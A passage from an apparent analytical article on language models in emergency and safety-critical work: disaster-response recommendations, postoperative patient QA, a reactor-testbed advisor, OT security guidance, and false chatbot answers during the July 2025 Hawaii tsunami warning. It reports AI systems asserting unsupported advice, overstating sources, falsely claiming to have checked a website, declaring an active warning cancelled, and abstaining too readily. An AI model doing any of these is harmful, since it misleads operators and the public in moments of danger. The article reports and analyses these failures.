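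The plain agent's overall scores also look too low for the two Qwen3 models. The paper reports 2.23 for the 8B model and 2.15 for the 32B. Averaging the four tier scores, weighted by number of questions, gives 2.56 and 2.54, almost the same as the full system's 2.57 for both. The difference might come from counting unfinished runs as zero in one figure but not in the other.

The full system's multi-table scores are more informative because they depend largely on whether its numbers match the reference. Even the best model averaged under 3 out of 5. Xiao and colleagues found that some queries left out a necessary table or filtered by county in the wrong table, which could return no rows or wrong totals. In the Hidalgo County example, the answer scored 3.5 even though it omitted the number of priority cells for search and rescue (the correct number was 2,597).

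### Recommendations that no table contains

The Hidalgo County answer made five recommendations: activate mutual aid, prepare a field hospital, arrange a federal damage assessment, resupply generator fuel and prioritise search and rescue. None of them is in the tables. The case for sending fuel combines three sources:

| Step in the argument | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The county is flooding | The user |
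| Six cells with hospitals have a high flood risk | The database |
| Floods can block roads, cut off supplies and exhaust backup power | Causal links in the graph |
| Someone should resupply generator fuel | The model |

This is a much better basis than the forest fire system had for sending drones to North Forest. Every causal link needs a cited source or an obvious mechanism, so an analyst can question it. But the links describe what floods tend to do, and nothing in the retrieved data shows that any road in Hidalgo County is blocked or that any generator is running low. The evidence would support a recommendation to check fuel supplies because flooding can cut off deliveries, but not a claim that the hospitals are cut off.

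A long chain is also less certain than any of its links. Each link in the graph has a confidence weight between 0 and 1. If the four links from flooding to hospital failure each had a weight of 0.8, and the weights were independent probabilities, the whole chain would have a probability of about 0.41. The paper doesn't describe any such calculation or show the weights in the answer.

The scoring encourages recommendations without checking them. In this example, the answer earned half a point for making at least two, whatever they were.

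The system limits recommendations by criticality level. At levels 1 and 2 they are informational, at level 3 they can include an active response, and at levels 4 and 5 they can include life-safety missions. The model sets the level mainly from the wording of the question. Any mention of a Category 5 hurricane gets a 5, while a hypothetical or planning question gets at most a 3, which still allows active-response recommendations.

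This threshold measures how urgent the situation sounds, not the quality of the evidence, so a level 5 question about a county with mostly missing data could still produce life-safety missions. A stricter system could also require a minimum share of valid data, or it could stop and refer the question to a person, as Besanson's design can.

Xiao and colleagues exclude autonomous decisions and evacuation orders from the system's intended uses. A qualified analyst should review every output before anyone acts on it. They also warn that confident answers organised around official emergency roles could seem more authoritative than they are, especially under time pressure.

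But the paper describes no software that enforces these limits. The system's category for life-safety operations includes evacuation, and its prompt gives "identify SAR / shelter / evacuation zones" as an example question for that category (SAR is search and rescue). An official in a hurry could easily turn a list of evacuation zones into an evacuation order.

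## Patients after surgery: a graph alone produced the most hallucinations

In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared three systems that answer questions about recovering from surgery, when patients at home have to recognise danger signs and decide whether to call for help. The system that relied on a graph had the highest "hallucination risk", at 0.436, compared with 0.132 for one that searched text and 0.108 for one that did both. This is surprising because a knowledge graph holds separate facts that anyone can check, which would seem to prevent invented answers.

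A clinical team wrote the 250 questions, and no patients took part. Of these questions, 200 were about routine matters such as diet, driving and wound care, 20 described emergencies, and 30 were on unrelated subjects such as the weather, which the systems were supposed to decline to answer.

### What each system gave the model

All three systems draw on the same postoperative guidance document and use Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the answers. The model is instructed to use only the retrieved evidence.

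For the graph-only system, rule-based software converted the document into a graph with eight kinds of node, such as symptoms and medications, and five relations, such as `Managed_With`. The system handles a question in five steps:

1. It matches terms in the question to as many as four nodes.
2. It collects the facts attached to those nodes and the facts one link further on, so that it can get from a symptom to a complication and from there to an instruction to call the surgeon.
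3. It scores the facts and keeps at most 16. A direct fact starts at 1.00 and a more distant one at 0.65, and both gain points for clinical importance and for overlap with the question.
4. It adds the passages that the facts came from.
5. Gemini writes the answer.

The "graph-only" system also included text, giving Gemini about 14 facts and eight passages on average. The text-only system gave it the eight passages most similar to the question, so the two systems differed mainly in how they chose passages.

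The combined system runs both searches, searches the text again with terms from the graph facts, and keeps the ten best pieces of evidence. If it abstains and the text-only system has a better answer, it uses that answer word for word. This happened for 112 of the 250 questions. If the rule worked as described, the combined system at first declined to answer almost half the questions. That is hard to reconcile with the graph-only system's abstention rate of 0.8%, so the actual trigger may have been looser than the description.

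### How the answers were graded

Three clinicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect without knowing which system had written it, and the majority decided. The hallucination figures come from a separate evaluation judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that wrote the answers, so the usual doubts about self-preference apply. It received all three answers to a question together with a reference answer and scored each from 1 to 5 on several measures. Software converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted 0.5 or higher as a pass, so a 3 passed. Hallucination risk is the share of answers that scored below 0.5 on the measure of freedom from hallucination.

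| Share of answers that passed | Graph only | Text only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (clinicians) | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Factually correct (judge) | 40.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Faithful (judge) | 26.8% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| Complete (judge) | 22.4% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| Safe (judge) | 53.6% | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Free of hallucination (judge) | 56.4% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

The graph-only system did far worse on every measure. The clinicians agreed with the judge about that, so bias in the judge can't fully explain the gap.

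The difference between the combined and text-only systems is much less certain. The combined system had 27 hallucination failures and the text-only system had 33, a relative reduction of 18.2% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 32.8%). An interval that excludes zero normally goes with a p-value below 0.05, but the p-value here was 0.771 after correction for three comparisons and would be about 0.26 without the correction. These results are hard to reconcile, and a difference of six answers is too small to settle the matter. The combined system also had one more safety failure than the text-only system.

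Neither of the better systems was safe enough to use alone. Each handled only 15 of the 20 emergencies correctly, compared with 13 for the graph-only system. Both missed a sudden loss of feeling in an arm and a hot, swollen, painful leg, which can mean a blood clot. Prabha and colleagues conclude that a clinician should review every answer before a patient sees it.

The panel's "hallucination" label also doesn't show whether an answer went beyond the retrieved data, because the judge compared each answer with the reference answer instead. If a patient asked about baths and the graph returned facts about drains, Gemini could repeat those facts accurately and still fail for misleading the patient. The researchers planned a separate check of faithfulness, but it failed to run, and they left it out. So we don't know how many of the graph-only system's 109 failures contained claims that the retrieved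 data didn't support.

### A graph as the source, a model as the author

A language model wrote the graph-only answers, as it did the others, so the result does not necessarily count against structured data. It is unclear whether the model was filling gaps left by the graph.

Prabha and colleagues blame the search, which they say missed necessary facts in the graph when questions used everyday wording. "Can I have a bath?" didn't match the node for shower restrictions, and "my scar is itchy" didn't match wound pruritus, the medical term for itching. The system still returned an average of about 14 facts per question, so when the match failed, Gemini probably received facts about something else.

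The graph-only system abstained on only two of 250 questions, partly by design. If Gemini abstained when the system had found some evidence, the software prompted it to try again. This makes sense when a model abstains too readily, but it also pushes the model to answer when it was right to abstain because the evidence was incomplete.

By an automated measure, the graph-only evidence supported 70% of the content of the reference answers on average, compared with 80% for the text-only evidence. That gap may not fully explain why accuracy was 39 percentage points lower with the graph alone. The missing content may have included the most important facts, or Gemini may have made poor use of the evidence it had. Its graph-only answers were less than half as long as its text-only ones, and clinicians often found them incomplete. Accuracy also ranged from 90% on pain management to 0% on diet, where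 a patient needs several connected instructions.

Gap-filling therefore probably caused some of the hallucinations, but the study doesn't establish how many. The paper's example of a triple, which links fever to wound infection by the relation `Expected_After`, shows how a gap could arise. The triple doesn't include a temperature at which the patient should call, so a model given only that triple would be going beyond the data if it said "call if it goes above 38°C", even if the advice is sensible.

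In all of these systems, the model, rather than a database, wrote the answer. The graph only supplied text for the prompt, selected by a score. An exact query for restrictions on baths would have returned nothing, because they are listed under showers in the graph. That would have been unhelpful, but it would not have produced a false instruction. The figure of 0.436 is therefore evidence about models that read extracts from a graph, and it has little bearing on a system that runs a query and shows the result table. The graph was also basic. Prabha and colleagues didn't connect it to a standard medical vocabulary, which would have supplied many of the missing synonyms, and they describe its performance as a lower bound.

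### When the evidence falls short

Other experiments control what information is missing. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved material sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. They labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and found the material insufficient for 52. On those 52, five models from 2024 abstained 50–73% of the time and answered wrongly 15–40% of the time. The remaining answers were right, either by luck or because the models had learned the answer in training.

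Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is welcome, since the retrieved material did answer some of the questions.

Newer experiments suggest that models respond better when the information they need is missing completely than when it is missing only in part. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When no passage contained the answer, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and most of those answers repeated the wrong answer from the passage.

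Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave twelve open models a similar instruction but used near misses, such as passages that name the right people and events but lack one necessary fact. The models answered 40–99% of these questions. The gap between 3% in Setiawan's test and 40% here may exist because Setiawan removed all the supporting passages, while many of the near misses kept some, and because Setiawan's software required every reply to include an explicit decision to answer or abstain.

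A direct test of partial evidence comes from Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*. They asked which disease a drug treats or should not be used with, and offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Some passages named the exact disease, some named only its family (hyperlipidemia, for example, when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia), and some named neither. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

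| What the passage names | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | 71.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| Only its family | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| Neither | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |

An accurate but vague passage, which named the disease's family but not the disease, produced seven times as many wrong answers as a passage that named neither. It also produced more correct ones, so whether it helps depends on how harmful a mistake would be. To check that the questions themselves weren't responsible, the researchers edited passages that named the disease. Across the models, abstention was 17.4 points lower when the researchers replaced the disease with its family than when they deleted the sentence naming it. Instructing the models to abstain when the passage named only a broad category didn't solve the problem.

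This may have happened to Gemini in the surgical test. Facts about wounds and drains are close enough to a question about baths to make an answer seem possible.

Instructions work well in some settings. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admissions and supplied material that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and a small Llama model did so for 90%. Adding a sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when a part wasn't covered reduced these figures to zero and 6%, respectively. But the test has only 30 cases, and the surgical systems already had a similar instruction, so adding one does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

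The errors that remained after the instruction were harder to notice. The models tended to state claims more strongly than their sources did, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". In a surgical answer, "most patients can drive after two weeks" could become "you can drive after two weeks". Haiku, acting as judge, found such errors in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same answers.

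Models can also abstain too readily. The twelve open models that answered so many near misses refused up to 30% of the questions whose answers were in the evidence. Contradictory evidence also tests a model's caution, and operators face it whenever two sensors disagree. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 recognised every contradiction and abstained, but many other models followed one of the sources.

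A system can also check the evidence before a model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built a checker called RINSE that tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them as sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient set higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a frontier model prompted to judge sufficiency. In the surgical system, a low score could have directed the patient to the clinic's phone line instead of triggering a second attempt by Gemini.

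### Filling gaps in the graph

Sometimes the graph lacks the needed fact, so better matching can't find it. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to about 30% of the facts behind each question and compared the effects of removing different ones. Removing facts next to the answer did the most damage. Removing facts around the question's starting point often made no difference and sometimes improved the result. How complete a graph is overall is therefore a poor guide to its reliability. For example, a surgical graph could lose many details about fever without much harm, but not the link from fever to "call the surgeon".

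Some systems try to restore facts missing from the graph. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, avoid asking a language model for new facts because it may invent them. Their software learns patterns from the rest of the graph and proposes likely entities, and the model only chooses among these. This limits invention, but the added links are still predictions. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) scores added facts separately on whether they match the deleted ones and whether a source passage supports them, because a model can add a true fact that cannot be traced to a source.

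GenSPARQL, which Wu and colleagues presented in November 2026, puts the model inside the query. Its operator, `GENOP`, takes a prompt, the variables to fill, the name of a model and a similarity threshold. A query for the positions of Argentina's footballers, which the graph doesn't record, might look like this:

```
SELECT ?name ?pos
WHERE {
  ?p ex:playsFor wd:Q79800 ;
     rdfs:label ?name .
  GENOP("Position of {?name}?", (?pos), ex:model, 0.85)
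}
```

The database first finds the 26 Argentine players. It then puts each name into its own prompt, sends the 26 prompts to the model and stores the replies, such as "Forward", in `?pos`. Because the ordinary patterns and filters run first, the model doesn't have to process all 1,248 players in the graph.

GenSPARQL's three models were 55–59% accurate on players' positions, but those figures count only the players for whom a model gave an answer. Qwen3-8B left a quarter of the positions blank, so it gave the correct position for only about 41% of the players. Even the answers it did give were slightly less accurate than those of the other two models, which answered almost every time.

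`GENOP` can also request a list, such as the teams in the World Cup. A similarity search then matches each name in the reply to an entity in the graph. Between 20% and 61% of the names the models produced had no corresponding entity. At a threshold of 0.85, the search correctly matched 83% of the names that had one and made one false match.

Users can partly distinguish generated values from stored ones. GenSPARQL never writes generated values into the graph, so an ordinary query won't return them later. The demonstration website shows which names the model generated and which entities they matched, and anyone who reads the query can see which variables `GENOP` fills. But the result table doesn't label generated values. It shows an unmatched value as plain text, like a stored name, and a matched value as the identifier of a real entity. The identifier makes the value look even more like a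 record, although the model may have been wrong to list that entity. Wu and colleagues leave open how to measure the uncertainty of generated values and carry it through a query.

This may be acceptable for famous footballers, but a model could only guess the reading of the silent methane sensor S4. GenSPARQL would return the guess as text, and standard SPARQL can't compare text with the number 1.0, so the filter would drop S4 without a warning. An engineer could fix that by converting the text to a number, but then a guess of 0.7 would keep S4 off the alarm list as if the sensor had measured safe air. The query with `OPTIONAL` gives the operator better information because it returns S4 with a blank.

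## A reactor test loop: predictions from a simulation and advice to the operator

A simulation can also supply values that no sensor has recorded, and engineers can measure how wrong its predictions are. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o to a test loop and its digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment. GPT-4o received live readings and the twin's predictions, and wrote forecasts, warnings and advice for the operator.

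The test loop at Texas A&M University imitates the flow of heat in a small modular nuclear reactor. Four electric heaters with a combined limit of 15.7 kW replace the nuclear fuel and warm the fluid in the first loop. Heat exchangers then pass the heat to a second loop and on to a third. A motor moves a dummy control rod in and out among the heaters. In a real reactor, an inserted control rod absorbs neutrons and lowers the power.

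### From the sensors to the prompt

A reading passes through several pieces of ordinary software before it reaches the model:

1. An industrial controller samples the temperature, pressure, flow and electrical sensors ten times a second.
2. A server makes the readings available to other programs through OPC-UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment.
3. A program collects the readings and calculates the heaters' power in kilowatts as volts × amps / 1,000.
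4. The program turns the numbers into labelled text, such as "Primary Loop Temperatures" followed by five locations and five values.
5. It adds the twin's predictions and the operator's question. The model's standing instructions include two limits, 80°C for the coolant loops and 200°C for the heaters.
6. GPT-4o writes an answer, which appears on the operator's dashboard.

The prompt includes the whole set of readings, so no similarity search can leave out the one that matters. But with only one value per sensor, it shows no trend, as in the methane example. Lim and colleagues also gave GPT-4o no tools, so it couldn't run the twin again, look up earlier readings or open an operating procedure.

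The twin is based on a physics code called SAM (System Analysis Module), which the researchers sped up with a neural network. The network's dataset covers about an hour of readings. The network uses the last 30 seconds of readings and the power the operator wants to predict the next 10 seconds, including the control settings. By repeating this step, it simulated almost six minutes in 0.57 seconds.

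### A prediction with a known error

In the one scenario Lim and colleagues publish, the loop is idle at about 26°C with the rod fully inserted. The operator wants 1.89 kW of electric power and asks for an analysis of the current state, a forecast and any safety concerns. The loop generates no electricity, so the software estimates what a real plant would produce from the heat that reaches the third loop.

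The researchers also compared the twin's predictions for this scenario with the true values:

| Quantity | Twin's prediction | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating power | 5,332 W | 5,000 W | 6.6% too high |
| Electric power | 1,096 W | 1,889 W | 42% too low |
| One heater's temperature | 89.6°C | 93.0°C | 3.4°C too low |

The average temperature error was 3.15°C, and the largest was about 4.5°C. The paper also reports smaller errors for other uses of the twin. The physics code alone had an average error of 0.67°C at the first loop's outlet, and the neural network's typical error was 1.42°C when it predicted only 10 seconds ahead. The 3.15°C figure is the relevant one because the prompt contained predictions for several minutes ahead, but it comes from a single run.

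An operator can use an imperfect prediction when its largest error is known. The twin predicts that the first loop's outlet will reach 37.7°C. Adding the largest error gives about 42°C, which is far below the 80°C limit.

The direction of the error also matters. The twin's temperatures were mostly 2–4°C too low, which reduces the safety margin for an upper limit, although Lim and colleagues describe this as a conservative bias that adds to the margin. If the twin predicts 78°C and the loop reaches 81°C, the operator gets no warning.

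The prompt doesn't list any of these errors. It gives the heater's predicted temperature as 89.63°C, with no margin of error, and leaves out the predicted electric power, which had the largest error. The twin predicted that the loop would deliver only 58% of the power the operator wanted. The model never received that prediction and concluded that the system could meet the demand. This conclusion was correct according to the true values, but it contradicted the twin's prediction.

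### Tracing the reply

The printed reply is mostly faithful to its input, much more so than the forest fire system's reply. Its main statements come from four places:

| Statement in the reply | Source | Compared with the input |
|---|---|---|
| All four heaters are at 26.65°C | Sensors | Correct |
| The heaters must stay below 200°C and the loops below 80°C | Standing instructions | Correct |
| Power will reach about 5.33 kW with the rod at 65.91% | Twin | Correct |
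| Pressure may fall slightly and flow will stay stable | Twin | Correct |
| The third loop's temperatures are close to those expected | Model | Wrong for the outlet, at 26.4°C against a predicted 32.1°C |
| Heat transfer from the first loop seems inadequate | Model | No support |
| Sudden rod movements could destabilize the system | Model | General engineering knowledge |

The twin produces all the numerical forecasts, and the language model makes errors in interpreting them, especially when it uses a forecast as a standard for the present. The twin predicted the loop's state after the power increase. The language model compared the idle loop with those values, found it too cold, and suggested that heat wasn't reaching the second loop. An operator could waste time looking for a fault in a working heat exchanger. The prompt probably contributed to the error by labeling the predictions as "expected"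 values.

The reply also recommends moving the rod to about 65.91% to raise the power to 5.33 kW. The heat in this loop comes from electric heaters with their own controller, whereas in a reactor moving the rod would change the power. The twin predicts the heater setting and the rod position as separate signals, and the paper doesn't describe any way for the rod to change the heaters' power. If there is none, an operator who followed this advice would move the rod without heating the water.

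### Steps of 5% with 30-second holds

Lim and colleagues say the model gave more specific advice than this: change the controls in steps of 5%, wait 30 seconds after each step, and stop at a rod position of 80% to decide whether to continue. They present these instructions as an improvement on generic advisory systems.

None of the three numbers appears in the printed input or the printed reply, which only recommends adjusting the rod "gradually". The twin predicts the rod's final position, not how to move it there. The only 80 in the documented instructions is the coolant temperature limit. The researchers don't print those instructions in full, so they could include a procedure, but the researchers don't mention one, and the model had no tool for finding one. As far as the paper shows, the numbers came only from the model.

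Changing power in steps is sensible, but the hold time looks too short. When the researchers doubled the heating power in another test, the temperature took 280 seconds to complete 95% of its rise. They describe the rise as exponential, so the share completed after t seconds is roughly:

1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ = 280 / ln 20 ≈ 93 seconds

After 30 seconds, a little over a quarter of the rise would have appeared. Moving the rod from 100% to 66% takes seven steps, or three and a half minutes with the holds, so the operator would finish before the full effect of the first step appeared. This defeats much of the purpose of waiting. The step size is also no larger than the rod's positioning error, which the researchers give as ±5%.

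In this small loop, the heaters would stay far below their limit anyway. But the advice reads like an operating procedure, and an operator cannot tell that nobody measured, calculated or approved it. The 48-hour prediction in the forest fire system had the same problem.

A language model can skip the simulation even when one is available. *Grid-Mind*, a system for studying connections to power grids, gives a language model access to a solver that calculates how much load a grid can take. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a case in which the model gave a limit of about 127 MW without calling the solver, whose limit was 3.9 MW. In response, the developers used ordinary code to recognise such questions and send them straight to the solver.

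The step advice could get a similar check. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose a design in which a model suggests how to recover from a fault and a separate simulation or set of rules tests every suggestion before the system acts on it. The Texas loop already has most of the parts this design needs. The software could enter the power increase as a series of smaller demands and have the twin predict the temperatures after each one.

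### One printed scenario

The validation consists of one question with one reply, plus a test with faulty data. In that test, Lim and colleagues gave the model anomalies such as negative flow rates and temperature inversions, where one part of a loop is hotter or colder than its position allows. They report that the model flagged these correctly and warned the operator, but not how many anomalies they tried, how large these were or how often the model raised a false alarm. They print none of the warnings.

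One line of code could catch every negative flow rate, but a check for temperature inversions needs a threshold. The printed prediction contains an inversion, because the fluid is 0.4°C warmer at the entrance to the heat exchanger than at the pump before it, with no heater in between. The model didn't flag this in its reply, which was probably right, since the temperature sensors are accurate only to within 1°C. But without a threshold, nobody can say whether it should have.

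The researchers praise several abilities that the printed reply doesn't show. It doesn't include the outlet temperature of 37.71°C, a calculated safety margin or the 11°C rise in the first loop. The researchers may be describing other runs. They set the model's sampling temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.3, so repeated answers can differ.

They also write that the model explained why the power was zero although the heaters showed 35.78 volts and 0.72 amps. Its explanation was that the rod was fully inserted. But the software calculates power from volts and amps alone, and these readings multiply to 26 watts, or 0.03 kW after rounding. The software more likely printed 0.00 because it treats very small readings as zero. If so, the researchers counted a wrong diagnosis as a success.

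Lim and colleagues conclude that the case study confirms language models can be effective "digital advisors" in nuclear facilities. One scenario can show that the connection works and that the model can copy numbers accurately, but not how often the model makes mistakes, how it performs during a real fault, or whether operators decide better with it. No operators took part, and the paper doesn't report anyone carrying out the advice. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably flag the third loop's outlet temperature, but it still couldn't determine the right hold time without a procedure or a simulation of the steps.

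### The December 2025 guidance

Security agencies have taken a more cautious position. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies that run power plants, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology (OT) means systems that monitor or control physical processes, such as the controllers and sensors on the Texas loop.

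Because language models can make up plausible but false information, the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people and property.

The agencies also describe where AI is typically used, based on the Purdue model, which divides a plant's network into levels. Levels 0 to 3 run from the sensors through the local controllers and control-room screens to the systems that oversee a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Predictive models trained on plant data are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The twin's neural network fits this pattern, but GPT-4o doesn't because it reads live data and answers on the operator's dashboard.

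This placing of language models is a description of common practice, and the agencies don't forbid other uses. The whole document is voluntary. Its main recommendations for oversight and failsafes are:

- People should take part in decisions about critical operations, and AI should have little active control without them.
- Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs and define thresholds for safe behaviour.
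- They should learn in which conditions the AI fails and how its false alarms compare with real events.
- Plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails or performs too poorly.
- Safety procedures should cover the AI's own failures, including how to bypass it.

The Texas loop follows some of this advice. The controller keeps the essential safety interlocks, which work without the language model, and the loop is test equipment, where the agencies recommend trying AI before using it in a plant. But the researchers' diagram includes a path for sending the model's commands back to the loop, which the model can't use yet because it has no tools.

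By late 2026 language models were in use inside plant networks. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant from the equipment maker GE Vernova at two gas power plants. When a plant shuts itself down, engineers ask the assistant which signals could have caused it. The assistant can read alarms and past measurements but can't write to the control system.

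Fixed code retrieves the evidence through eight predefined operations, and the model explains the result. An earlier version, in which the model planned its own searches, sometimes answered without retrieving anything. In a test of 40 generated questions, a model judge scored this version at 94% for correctness and the earlier one at 85%.

The explanations can still go beyond the evidence. In one published example, the model correctly describes the logic behind a shutdown signal, then calls one of its inputs, L14HT, a "high-temperature condition". Nothing else in the example identifies L14HT as a temperature signal, so the model may have inferred this from the abbreviation. The engineer can at least compare the explanation with the retrieved logic, which the model cannot alter. Fu and Gabriel rely on measurements and engineers' judgment to establish what happened. In one shutdown, the records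 showed that a valve had received a command to close from 100 to 40 but had stayed near 97.

### When an answer becomes a decision

CISA and ASD's ACSC don't define the point at which helping with a safety decision becomes making one. They accept AI recommendations that support operators at level 3, so a recommendation alone doesn't cross their line. The operator in Texas could receive any of these answers to the same question:

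| Answer | What the operator still has to judge |
|---|---|
| The outlet is at 26.4°C | What will happen and whether it is safe |
| The twin predicts 37.7°C, and in testing it was about 3°C too low | Whether that is acceptable |
| The prediction is 42°C below the limit | Whether other limits matter |
| It is safe to increase the power | Whether to agree |
| Move the rod in steps of 5% and hold for 30 seconds | Whether to comply |

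INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* distinguishes attention signals, which flag an important decision without recommending anything, from action signals, which prescribe what to do. The last answer in the table is clearly an action signal, but the more important change comes one row earlier, with the word "safe". To call the increase safe, the model has to select which risks count. The printed reply concludes that the system can safely meet the demand if the operator addresses the concerns it lists. One of these is to keep the pressure within safe limits, but the documented prompt contains no pressure limit.

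Lim and colleagues give an example question that asks for this judgment, whether "it is safe to increase reactor power". They describe the system as support that doesn't replace human judgment. The operator formally decides, but in practice that depends on having the time and information to reach a different conclusion. An operator can compare a temperature with its limit in seconds, but has nothing to check the 30-second hold against, so accepting it means leaving that decision to the model.

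A plant could show readings and sourced predictions immediately, but send any new way of operating the controls through its ordinary process for approving changes, as the agencies suggest for recommendations from passive AI systems. It could also limit advice to approved procedures. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a prototype for nuclear control rooms that links its advice to written procedures, estimates the chance of human error, restricts its recommendations accordingly, and leaves the final decision to the operator.

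### The case for support and the risk of overreliance

The researchers' case for decision support is strongest when conditions are changing quickly. The printed prompt contains 27 readings and 25 predictions, and an operator may have to compare them all by eye while making decisions under time pressure. A model that summarises them in plain language reduces that effort.

Yang Liu, one of the testbed's authors, made a similar argument for another of the group's tools, which searches nuclear documents. In Texas A&M's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), Liu says that people should always stay involved, but that the tool does the reading and they "just need to verify". Users can verify the results of a document search by opening the source, but much of the testbed's advice has no source to open.

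The agencies worry that people will stop verifying the AI's output. An operator who relies on AI may miss a danger that it fails to detect, and may gradually lose the skills needed to run the equipment without it. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses.

Research supports the first worry, though less strongly for experts. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. But many such studies use participants with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies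 with evidence of automation bias and four without. When experts did tasks from their own work, the studies found much weaker evidence or none. Reactor operators are experts, so results from online volunteers may overstate their risk. Short experiments also can't measure the loss of skills over years.

Operators' skills matter because the recommended failsafe is often a return to manual control. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The survey doesn't show that AI caused this, but it suggests that many plants already have little capacity for manual operation.

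Testing the model alone can't show how much operators will rely on it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports research linking inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers recommend testing people and AI together, with good, mediocre and poor AI output. The Texas loop would suit such an experiment. Operators could receive sound advice in some runs and a hold time far too short in others, and experimenters could count how many noticed the error.

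## False cancellations during the July 2025 Pacific tsunami warning

Operators can compare an answer with their instruments, but people who ask a chatbot about a hazard from home may have no other source to check it against. On July 29, 2025, an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula led to a tsunami warning in Hawaii that lasted almost eight hours. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the warning was over while it was still active.

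### The warning, hour by hour

The official record is a series of 20 bulletins to Hawaii's emergency managers, beginning with the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025). The centre uses three levels of alert. A watch means a tsunami may be coming, and a warning calls for urgent action to protect lives. An advisory covers waves and currents that endanger swimmers, boaters and people near the shore.

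| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | The earthquake strikes |
| 1:33 pm | The centre issues a watch |
| 2:43 pm | It raises the watch to a warning, with the first wave due at 7:17 pm |
| 3:23 pm | Grok's time for the cancellation (the centre issued nothing) |
| 3:51 pm | The centre continues the warning |
| 8:00 pm | It reports waves reaching Hawaii |
| 10:38 pm | It lowers the warning to an advisory |
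| 8:58 am | It ends the advisory |

The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a reprint of an article from the San Francisco news site SFGATE, quotes Grok's false reply that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm "after data showed no significant waves. No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." A deep-ocean sensor had measured a 0.9-metre wave at 2:03 pm. The first wave was still almost four hours from Hawaii at 3:23, so nobody could have known then that it would have no impact. At 8:09 pm the water at Kahului, on Maui, rose 1.74 metres above its normal level.

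Four minutes after the false reply, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. It therefore had access to the correct information. But each user saw only one reply, and nothing in either reply gave a reason to doubt it.

People also complained about Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results. One critic, who had added "+ai" to a search to bring up an overview, called the result "dangerously wrong". The article doesn't print the overview, so readers can't judge the error. A Google spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly from new web content and now showed a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami. X didn't respond to SFGATE. Grok answered one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy", but the chatbot generated that reply, so it isn't a commitment from the company.

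A user of Google's Gemini chatbot posted an exchange with it in a forum thread, *I'm in an argument with my A.I. engine about the tsunami warning*. The user had read the warning on the government's tsunami website. Gemini replied that it had just checked the same site, quoted a banner saying that no warnings were in effect, and suggested that the user was looking at a test message. It later called the warning a hoax. The free version of Gemini confirmed the earthquake and the warnings. This is one person's account, but it shows that a model's claim to have checked a source also needs to be verified.

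### What the chatbots were reading

According to Grok's instructions from that month, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), it has "realtime access to the web and posts on X", so any post could be a source. Willison also reports that Grok's developer, xAI, had explained another embarrassing answer earlier in July by saying that when users asked Grok for its surname, its web search picked up a viral meme.

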